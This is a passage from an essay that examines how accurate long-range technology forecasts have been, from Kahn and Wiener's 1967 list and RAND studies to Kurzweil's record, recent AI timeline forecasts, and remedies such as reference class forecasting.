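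This rule is stricter than a majority vote. If five judges give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, the average is about 2.4 and the forecast fails, even though most of the judges thought it had come true. About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The judges gave their best grades to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst grades.

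In computing and communications, about 80 percent of the forecasts were right, while no other field reached 50 percent. Albright argues that this is because computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Forecasters could extend that trend, but they had no similar trend to use for hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener's score of 45 percent should be judged partly against how confident they were. Muehlhauser (2017) estimated their confidence from a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 5/6, or 83 percent, so they must have thought each item on the main list more likely than that. They should then have expected at least 83 hits, but they got about 45. They also wrote that they would probably agree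 with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser allows for milder readings, but Kahn and Wiener were far too confident on any of them.

It is harder to say whether anyone else would have done better, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts, or ordinary educated people, to judge the same 100 innovations. In his later review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasts lack such a comparison and that most forecasters gave no probabilities.

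### Early, late or never

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a larger and more varied sample in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. The sample contained 310 forecasts whose outcomes they could establish, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They applied the 30 percent rule, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late and still count as a success. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did.

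They also found that forecasters dated events too late about as often as too early. Mullins, who had worked on that study, got the same result in 2018 for forecasts of ten years or more. These results seem to refute the belief that forecasts are generally too optimistic.

A forecast's timing error can be measured only if the event has happened. Suppose ten inventions are forecast for 2000. Three arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005, and four have still not arrived when a researcher checks in 2018. The six measurable errors average zero, so the forecasts look unbiased, even though seven of the ten inventions had not arrived by 2000.

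Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis described events that had happened, so only those had a measurable timing error. Some of the other 187 were about population or the economy, where "too early" may mean little. But when a technology has still not appeared years after its forecast date, the forecaster expected it too soon.

Nearly all the expert forecasts in her sample came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. Of the 58 she analysed, 19 had come true, on average about six years before the predicted date, and 39 had not. RAND's experts were too cautious about the timing of the forecasts that came true, but they expected far too much overall. The six-year average may be an exaggeration, because some of the predictions seemed to describe things that already existed in 1964, like the bazooka.

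Technology forecasts run ahead of events mainly because forecasters predict things that do not arrive. When a predicted technology does arrive, it is about as likely to be earlier than forecast as later.

### What the success rates depend on

In Mullins's study, 37 percent of the long-range technology forecasts succeeded, more than double the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found beyond ten years. The same company did both studies and used the same rule, so most of the difference probably comes from which forecasts it collected. Mullins also found that the success rate did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 percent of the time, and those for more than twenty years ahead succeeded 37 percent of the time. The 30 percent rule contributes to this result because it is lenient on long forecasts.

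Accuracy varied even more between individual documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extended numerical trends, was right in 19 cases out of 28, and the RAND study, which asked experts for their opinions, in 11 out of 61. Across the whole sample, forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 49 percent of the time and those from expert opinion 17 percent. Fye and colleagues had found a similar advantage for numerical methods in predicting when events would happen, but experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually.

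Extending a trend is probably a better way to predict a date than asking a panel of experts. It is uncertain how much better, because the expert forecasts came almost entirely from one document and the numerical ones from three. NASA may have done well because it was forecasting its own field and controlled some of the funding. Muehlhauser points out that it is hard to tell why some forecasts were more accurate than others without a randomised trial or another strong way of identifying causes, and these studies looked back at existing forecasts.

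Mullins also compared the success rates with blind guessing. Her team imagined a guesser who picks any date up to 36 years ahead for an event that is equally likely in any year of a 59-year span. A 20-year guess counts as right if the event falls within a 12-year window, which would happen about 12 times in 59, or 20 percent of the time. Across guesses of all lengths, the team put the success rate at 21 percent.

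Her report says that every method beat the 21 percent expected from guessing, but expert opinion scored 17 percent. The test could show only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so although expert opinion passed, that does not mean it was better. Trends, computer models and scenarios comfortably beat 21 percent, though Muehlhauser was not convinced by the comparison with an imaginary guesser. The 59-year span used for that guesser was the longest forecast in the sample plus the largest error, and a different span would change the 21 percent.

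### Military technology for 2020

One group of long-range forecasts did much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

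The scoring rule accounts for some of this. A technology counted if, anywhere in the world, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, by 2020, however early it had arrived. If a 1996 forecast predicted a robot scout for 2020 and one entered service in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit, but it would be a miss under the 30 percent rule, which would allow only 2013 to 2027. But they also made the test harder by turning statements such as "this may be possible if research goes well" into plain predictions.

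Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption because armies often wait for a war before they buy, so counting purchases would have mixed up technical progress with politics. That is sensible for a laboratory deciding what to study, but it means the 0.76 measures what armies could have had rather than what they used. Both men held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory, and they present the score as support for using such forecasts to plan research. They admit that they did not count important technologies that all five sources had missed.

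As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Those about sensors, communications, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored 0.50.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
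| Wise | American, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Average grade of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Date within 30% | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more | Date within 30% | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 years or more | Date within 30% | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s | Working system by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |

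Each figure in this table mostly reflects the study's scoring rule, so none of them is a general measure of how accurate technology forecasts are. Two of the studies scored forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book. Albright's judges counted about 45 percent of its technology list as correct, while Mullins, using dates and a different selection of 32 forecasts from the book, counted 12 (38 percent) as correct.

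### Two scores for Ray Kurzweil

Estimates of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's accuracy differ far more. He says that 86 percent of his predictions have come true, while the software engineer Dan Luu puts the figure at 7 percent.

The higher figure covers 147 predictions. It counts 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", which means that they were off by a year or two:

(115 + 12) ÷ 147 = 86 percent

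Without the 12, the score is still 78 percent, so leniency about dates explains very little of the disagreement. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in an article praising the 86 percent score. That list may not match the 147 predictions exactly, which could account for some of the gap.

The rest comes from how generously each side reads a prediction. Luu requires more than a resemblance between a prediction and a later event. Admirers of another futurist, Buckminster Fuller, say he predicted Bitcoin, because he foresaw a system that would measure wealth in energy, and creating bitcoins uses energy. Luu gives Fuller no credit for this, because Bitcoin has hardly any of the properties that Fuller went on to describe.

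In a 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. In 2009 shops sold good dictation software, but nearly everyone typed. A grader who asks whether he foresaw the technology might give him credit, but one who asks whether most text was dictated has to mark him wrong. A list with many such predictions can score very high or very low, depending on which question the grader asks.

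Other predictions fail even on a generous reading. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Life expectancy was not rising at the predicted rate by 2011, and Kurzweil has since postponed the date.

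Kurzweil graded his own predictions, and Luu graded alone, with a low opinion of futurists. A panel like Albright's is better than either because its members can disagree. A high score can also be easy to get, for example by predicting every year that teleportation will not arrive that year. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for betting against other people's rash predictions.

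### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Recent forecasts about AI have often erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

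| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school pupils) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance is not proved wrong when it happens, since one in ten such events should happen. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation when all four events happen. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures. They were not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the four misses reflect one large mistake about the speed of AI.

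The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Neither general caution nor general enthusiasm explains these errors, because either would have skewed the forecasts on both subjects in the same direction.

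Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

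By the spring of 2026 forecasters had adjusted to faster progress, but some still underestimated it. The institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a round that began on April 20, 2026. One question used METR's time horizon, which measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The best AI model could then do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the public's was 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. This was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

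When the research group Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest of them to remain beyond AI for several years at least. In July 2025 Epoch added an even harder set, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That was 22 months after FrontierMath was introduced, sooner than Tao expected even allowing for the vagueness of "several years".

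Fast progress alone does not show that anyone's forecast was too low. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Showing that forecasters underestimated this progress would require a forecast from 2025 that gave a lower figure. The index also measures only capability, not how many clients have started giving such projects to AI.

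### Wrong forecasts and revised ones

Some forecasts overestimated how fast AI would progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, gave a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's figures for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a step that takes twelve months in the scenario would take about eighteen and a half. On these measures, *AI 2027* was over-optimistic about 2025, the same year that AI won the Olympiad gold that superforecasters had thought nearly impossible. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of the code was also too early.

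Those figures for 2025 were wrong, because events had fallen short of them by the end of the year. It is too early to judge the predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues had called 2027 the single most likely year for the change, but their median dates, by which they thought it at least as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of some other year is still 80 percent.

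*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their dates, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

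The largest change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is now five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, benchmark scores rose too fast in 2025, but AI sped up research too little by late 2026.

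The November revision is evidence of what the forecasters have learned, but it does not prove their earlier forecasts wrong. The superhuman researcher has not arrived, so the revision cannot show that those forecasts were too slow. An arrival in 2027 would be "before 2029", so it would fit Kokotajlo's old forecast as well as his new one.

Good forecasters change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but the changes should not be predictable. Someone who says 50 percent today and fully expects to say 70 percent next month already has a reason to say 70 percent. A forecaster who postpones a date by a year every year, as Kurzweil has done with life expectancy, repeats the same mistake. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, so its record does not show that fault.

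### Where forecasts do better and worse

Albright found that forecasters do best with computing and communications, as did Kott and Perconti. Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robots but could not determine why from their data. The most likely reason is the steady trends Albright described. Forecasters can still extend a trend too far or not far enough. Kurzweil relied on exponential growth in computing, and Luu scored his predictions at 7 percent, while John Kemeny's estimate of how much faster computers would become by 1990 was far too low. The 2022 tournament fits the pattern only partly. Its participants were too optimistic about machinery for hydrogen and carbon capture, as the older studies would suggest, but they badly underestimated progress in AI, even though it is a computing technology.

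There is less evidence that people forecast a technology's capability more accurately than its adoption. Wise found that Americans before 1940 predicted the effects of a technology significantly less well than the technology itself. Kott and Perconti reported a high score, but they counted only whether equipment existed. No study here used the same rule to score forecasts of when a given set of technologies would work and when people would use them. The history of programming also suggests that adoption is harder to predict, but FORTRAN is one exception. Its makers were wrong about when the compiler would work, and their customers adopted it within a year of getting it.

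## Why forecasts run ahead of events, and how to correct them

For about two years, the FORTRAN group kept expecting to finish its compiler in about six months. Its members were experts, and they could have learned from each missed date to doubt the next. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake closely, but it is only one of several reasons why technology forecasts run ahead of events.

### The planning fallacy

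In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report published as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own project to go to plan although they know that similar projects usually ran late. A writer planning a book, for example, knows what its chapters will contain and how many free weekends she has. She also knows how long her last three books took. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely too much on information about the case in front of them and too little on how similar cases turned out. Wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation, because people often make the mistake even when it hurts them.

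Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 psychology students in Canada who were close to finishing their theses. Each student predicted when they would hand in their thesis, then gave one date assuming everything went as well as it could and another assuming everything went as badly as it could.

| | Average number of days | Share who had finished by their own date |
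|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | – |

Fewer than half the students had finished by the date they gave for the worst case. The true delay was longer than the table shows, because the averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did.

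Reminding people of past experience was not enough to correct this bias. In a later experiment, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Some first recalled similar assignments, which they said they usually finished one day before the deadline, but their predictions were as over-optimistic as those of students who had not done so. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to work out how this assignment could take as long as the earlier ones. Their predictions were no closer to the actual finishing times on average, but they were as likely to be too late as too early.

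The planning fallacy seems to apply mainly to people's own work. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when someone else would finish the assignment, and the students guessed 8.5 days on average. The people doing it had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers were too pessimistic, even though they knew what the other person had predicted. Jarrett (2005) reports in *Is your time always running out?* that Buehler's later research found people planning in a group are even more optimistic than people planning alone, so release dates that companies set in meetings may be especially optimistic.

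This explains the late FORTRAN compiler well, but it explains much less about Isaac Asimov's forecast that every pupil would train in programming, because he would not be teaching them himself. A forecaster who predicts what schools or customers will do is more like one of Buehler's observers, so any over-optimism must have another cause.

### Steps that forecasters leave out

Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather is normal. Each problem is unlikely, but there is a good chance that at least one will occur. If a forecast depends on *n* independent conditions, and each has a chance *p* of being met, then

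chance that all are met = *p*ⁿ

A forecast that most office workers will make their own tools within ten years depends on five conditions. The AI has to work for people without training, employers have to allow the results, the tools need access to the company's data, and the workers have to know what they want and keep the tools working. If each condition is 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A forecaster who considers the conditions one at a time will find each of them likely and may not notice that the forecast as a whole is unlikely.

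Many of the missing steps lie between a working product and its users. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of technology, describes them as "mundane, repetitive, and stubborn": purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training, and staff who like their old routine. Its example is VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind help with finding cavities, but they bought the software for its coloured overlay, which they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. The company learned this only after leaving the laboratory.

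Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast too low. The five conditions are correlated, because an employer who approves the tools will probably give them data too. If the conditions were always met or failed together, the chance of meeting all five would be 80 percent. The forecaster may also have overlooked a second route to the same result. Two independent routes with a 33 percent chance each give a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Kemeny and Papert expected people to come to end-user programming through schools and simple languages, but far more came to it through spreadsheets.

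### Which forecasts people hear about

Even if forecasters had no bias, the forecasts that reach the public could be much too early. Suppose that 100 people forecast when a technology will arrive. Their average forecast is 20 years, which turns out to be correct. The standard deviation is 5 years, so about two-thirds of the forecasts fall between 15 and 25. The five earliest average about 10 years. If newspapers quote only those five, readers will expect the technology in half the time it takes, and will later conclude that experts cannot predict the future.

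The effect grows with the number of forecasters. If 1,000 people make forecasts with the same centre and spread, the five earliest average about 6 years. A fashionable subject attracts more forecasters, so the earliest dates predicted for it will be earlier even if nobody has become more optimistic.

This follows from arithmetic, but how much it matters depends on whether people really do repeat the earliest forecasts. There seems to be no systematic count of which forecasts newspapers repeat. Individual cases fit, such as the articles that left out Dario Amodei's hedges about software engineers. Forecasters are also selective about their own records. Luu found that those with poor records often promoted new predictions by citing a few old ones that had come true, or that vaguely resembled something that had happened.

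Selection cannot be the main explanation for the results of studies that counted forecasts. Albright's judges graded all 100 innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list, including the dull ones, and more than half failed. People who collect famous blunders also have reason to pick forecasts that were far too low. That is how the skeptical remark about home computers attributed to Ken Olsen became so well known.

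### Who gains from a bold forecast

The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* recommends expecting bias in data from anyone with an interest in how people interpret it. James Martin had such an interest, because he advised companies on the kind of tools he said would replace programmers. So do the firms that sell low-code platforms and repeat Gartner's forecasts about them, and so does Gartner, which sells research to companies that buy and sell technology.

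*What's Behind Technological Hype* (Funk, 2019) described how such interests reinforce one another. Popular books promised rapid change, venture capital and a rising stock market supported these promises, and the media spread them before there was evidence of higher productivity or mass unemployment. Funk included AI in this "speculative bubble", along with blockchain and driverless vehicles. Three years later ChatGPT appeared, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at some large companies. Funk may have been right about who gained from the claims in 2019, but their interests were a poor guide to what AI would be able to do.

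Sociologists study the effects of such promises in a field called the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described how a promise can become an obligation. Researchers promise a result to win funding, the funders build the promise into their plans, and the researchers then have to work towards it or lose their support. Nobody can prove in advance what an untried technology will do, so investors have to rely on predictions. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams call analyst firms such as Gartner "promissory organisations" because they make a business of producing and judging these predictions.

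A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Luu recalls that the chip industry published a roadmap of how fast it expected transistors to shrink, and that companies raced to beat it and, for a while, consistently did. An over-optimistic forecast may attract the money and effort that make it less wrong, although this works better for transistors, which a few companies control, than for the habits of millions of computer users.

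People can be over-optimistic even when they have nothing to gain. Buehler's students had no obvious reason to mislead a telephone interviewer about their theses. A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can also be closer to the truth than one without. Amodei's company sells the AI whose progress he was predicting, and his forecast about code was too early, but it was more accurate than the view that little would change.

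### Enthusiasts and everyone else

Many people who predicted that everyone would program loved programming. Alan Kay imagined that one of the first programs a computer's owner wrote would filter out advertising. Seymour Papert hoped that programming would do for other children what gears had done for him. Both may have assumed that other people would enjoy what they enjoyed.

Psychologists call this false consensus. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought that 62 percent of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought that only 33 percent would, so at least one group's estimate was badly wrong.

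Luu found an extreme case in the futurist Jacque Fresco. In 1969 Fresco wrote that one could predict the future by knowing what values people would hold, and he assumed they would share his. He expected people to apply the scientific method to every part of their lives. Luu found that none of Fresco's predictions whose dates had passed were accurate.

*The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, a short essay, calls "the human factor" the main difficulty, because inventors cannot know what, if anything, people will want to do with an invention. In its example, people expected the railway to replace the horse, but railways increased trade, and horses had to take the extra goods to the station. The number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905. Something similar happened to programmers after FORTRAN, since easier programming led people to want more programs. The number of horses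 did eventually fall, once motor vehicles could also take goods to the station.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who enjoy programming more also make bolder forecasts about it. At least one expert, VisiCalc programmer Bob Frankston, avoided the mistake. He wrote in 1979 that getting everyone to learn BASIC was not the answer.

### Amara's law

People who defend an early forecast often quote Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, who said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates this to 1978 and also cites a similar line from the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider's *Libraries of the Future* (1965), which calls it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done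 in five or ten. Bill Gates wrote a version comparing two years with ten in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023).

One reason to expect such a pattern is that adoption usually follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as few people are left to adopt. A forecaster who draws a straight line will be too high early on and too low later. In the invented example below, 1 percent of people use a technology at the start. The forecaster expects that share to rise by 3 percentage points a year, but the ratio of users to non-users doubles every two years.

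| Year | Straight-line forecast | Actual users |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 4% |
| 8 | 25% | 14% |
| 12 | 37% | 39% |
| 16 | 49% | 72% |
| 20 | 61% | 91% |

Digitopoly gives a more general reason for both halves of the law. Technologists focus on the technology and neglect the economy around it. At first they overlook the obstacles to adoption, and later how much people will build on the technology once those obstacles are gone. In the era of the file-sharing service Napster, digital music produced lawsuits and falling revenue. Two decades later, streaming had changed how people sell, find and listen to music, after a long series of uncoordinated decisions by companies.

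Amara's law is almost impossible to test because its wording leaves open how long the short run is, what counts as an effect, and whose estimates it covers. Anyone whose forecast has failed can say that the short run is not over. A fair test would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. For each technology, it would also need forecasts of the same quantity for two dates, such as the share of adults using it after 3 years and after 20.

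The evidence for the law is mixed. Home computers fit it fairly well, with a boom and a slump in the early 1980s and a machine in half of American homes by 2000. But Kahn and Wiener expected too much even over 33 years, which most people would consider the long run. Human hibernation, for example, still hasn't arrived. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI over only three years. The law describes technologies that start slowly and eventually succeed, and at the time of a forecast nobody can be sure which ones those are.

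### The hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle charts a similar idea. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn noticed in 1995 that press coverage of a new technology would rise, fall and often disappear, then return a year or two later. Her curve starts with a "technology trigger", climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then rises up a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Every year Gartner marks where it thinks dozens of technologies are on the curve. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presented the charts as a way for companies to decide when to adopt a technology.

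If technologies followed the curve, a buyer could ignore the peak and wait for the slope. Researchers disagree about how many do. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study of 151 technologies, most of which went through all five stages. But *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), which tries to give the curve a theoretical basis, reports that scientists had found little experimental support for it. *Sora is Incredible and Scary* (2024), a paper on AI video, draws on two earlier studies to suggest that a technology may have several peaks or not follow the curve.

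The largest challenge to Gartner's hype cycle came from The Economist's *Free exchange* in 2024. The magazine followed technologies over time, using Gartner's placements and other data, and found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Many others spread without that swing from excitement to disappointment. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never came out, so a buyer who expected each of them to recover would have been wrong more often than right. If both figures describe the same technologies, about half of all those tracked fell into the trough.

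Some of the disagreement may come from the data. A study that relies on Gartner's charts partly tests whether Gartner's analysts move technologies along their own curve, as one would expect. An independent test needs one measure of excitement, such as the number of news stories, and a separate measure of use. Even a good fit would not show that the maturing of technologies causes the curve. In a 2026 paper, Tomoya Akiyama and colleagues argued that social dynamics alone can produce the same rise, fall and recovery in people's expectations.

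The charts have also left out technologies that mattered. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* judged that the charts' predictions had held up "Not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020) lists among its lessons that many technologies die, and that nobody noticed some major ones even when they were becoming mainstream. Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, adds that promoters of failed technologies like the curve because it makes success look inevitable.

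A technology's place on the curve is a poor guide to its capability, as AI shows. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) put generative AI, which produces text, pictures and code, past the peak of inflated expectations. That may have accurately described how managers felt, but it would have been a bad reason to expect slower progress, since AI's share of new code at Google rose from about a quarter to three-quarters in the next year and a half. In October 2026 Gartner (2026) wrote that some AI technologies were "accelerating faster than expected".

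### Why some forecasts are too low

A good explanation of over-optimism should also account for John Kemeny's estimate of computer speed and the superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress, which were far too low. Most of the causes can make forecasts either too optimistic or too pessimistic, but the planning fallacy only makes them too optimistic.

| Cause | How it makes forecasts too high | How it could make them too low |
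|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | People ignore how late their own earlier projects were | It does not |
| Missing steps | Forecasters overlook conditions | Forecasters overlook other routes |
| Selection | People repeat the earliest forecasts | People repeat the most dismissive ones |
| Incentives | Sellers and fundraisers gain from promises | Owners of an older product gain from doubt |
| Projection | Enthusiasts expect others to share their interest | People with no use for a product expect others to have none |
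| Straight-line thinking | The early part of an S-curve is below the line | The later part is above it |

Straight-line thinking probably explains Kemeny's error best. Someone used to steady yearly improvements can easily overlook how quickly they compound. The same thinking may have affected forecasts in the 2022 tournament, though some participants may have doubted that recent progress in AI would last.

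The table also shows why a flat rule such as "double every estimate" would be a poor correction. It would have improved the FORTRAN group's date for the compiler but made Kemeny's forecast of computer speed even worse.

### Starting from similar cases

Kahneman and Tversky recommended a different starting point. Instead of asking what could go wrong with this project, the forecaster asks how long such projects usually take. Their procedure begins with choosing a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and finding out how those cases turned out. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates have predicted results, and moves the estimate towards the class average. In the simplest version,

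corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where *r* is 1 if such estimates are perfectly reliable and 0 if they are worthless. Suppose that similar tools took 20 years on average to reach half of their possible users, and an expert expects 6 years for a new one. If *r* is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 20 + 0.3 × (6 − 20), or about 16 years. These figures are invented. Kahneman and Tversky described their procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

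The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg provided much of the later evidence. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 large transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, describes how Flyvbjerg's simplified method uses comparisons like these.

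The first official use of reference class forecasting was for a tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The planners had estimated £255 million and added about a quarter for unexpected costs, for a total of £320 million. Among the rail projects in the reference class, half had overrun by 40 percent or less, and four-fifths by 57 percent or less. A budget of £357 million would therefore have an even chance of being enough, and one of £400 million an 80 percent chance. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. It combined parts of two planned lines, so its cost doesn't directly test the estimates, but the higher ones were not too cautious.

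Flyvbjerg believes that many planners deliberately understate costs to get projects approved. If he is right, better statistics won't help unless someone makes planners use them. Critics such as Peter Love reply that much of the measured overrun comes from changes to a project after the first estimate. Past overruns are still informative, because a city with a fixed budget needs to know what such projects end up costing, whether the cause is optimism, dishonesty or later changes to the project.

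Technology forecasters rarely have 258 comparable cases. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with few useful precedents. They suggested that it sometimes helps to forecast a different quantity. The costs of new products differ too much to compare directly, but the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets may be comparable.

The same method works for dates if we divide the time something took by the time its forecaster allowed. The FORTRAN compiler took about 4.5 times as long as predicted, counting from January 1955. A computer chess champion took 3.9 times as long as Herbert Simon expected. At its recent rate of growth, the low-code market would take about 1.8 times as long to reach $21.2 billion as Forrester forecast. The tenfold increase in computer speed that Kemeny predicted took only 0.4 times as long as he allowed. Four hand-picked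 cases are too few for a base rate. Even with more cases, an average would be too optimistic, because forecasts of things that have never happened have no ratio to include.

### Do six failures count against the seventh?

People have used the history of programming in this way to dismiss the latest predictions. They list what was previously expected to make professional programmers unnecessary, or at least to end their control over programming: COBOL, Simon's self-programming computers, fourth-generation languages, program generators such as The Last One, CASE tools and low-code platforms. All six predictions failed, they argue, and AI is the seventh.

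The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, then

chance that the next attempt succeeds = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With no successes in six attempts, the chance is 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before the first attempt, and that the attempts are independent and share the same success rate. The added 1 and 2 keep the answer above zero even when something has not happened yet.

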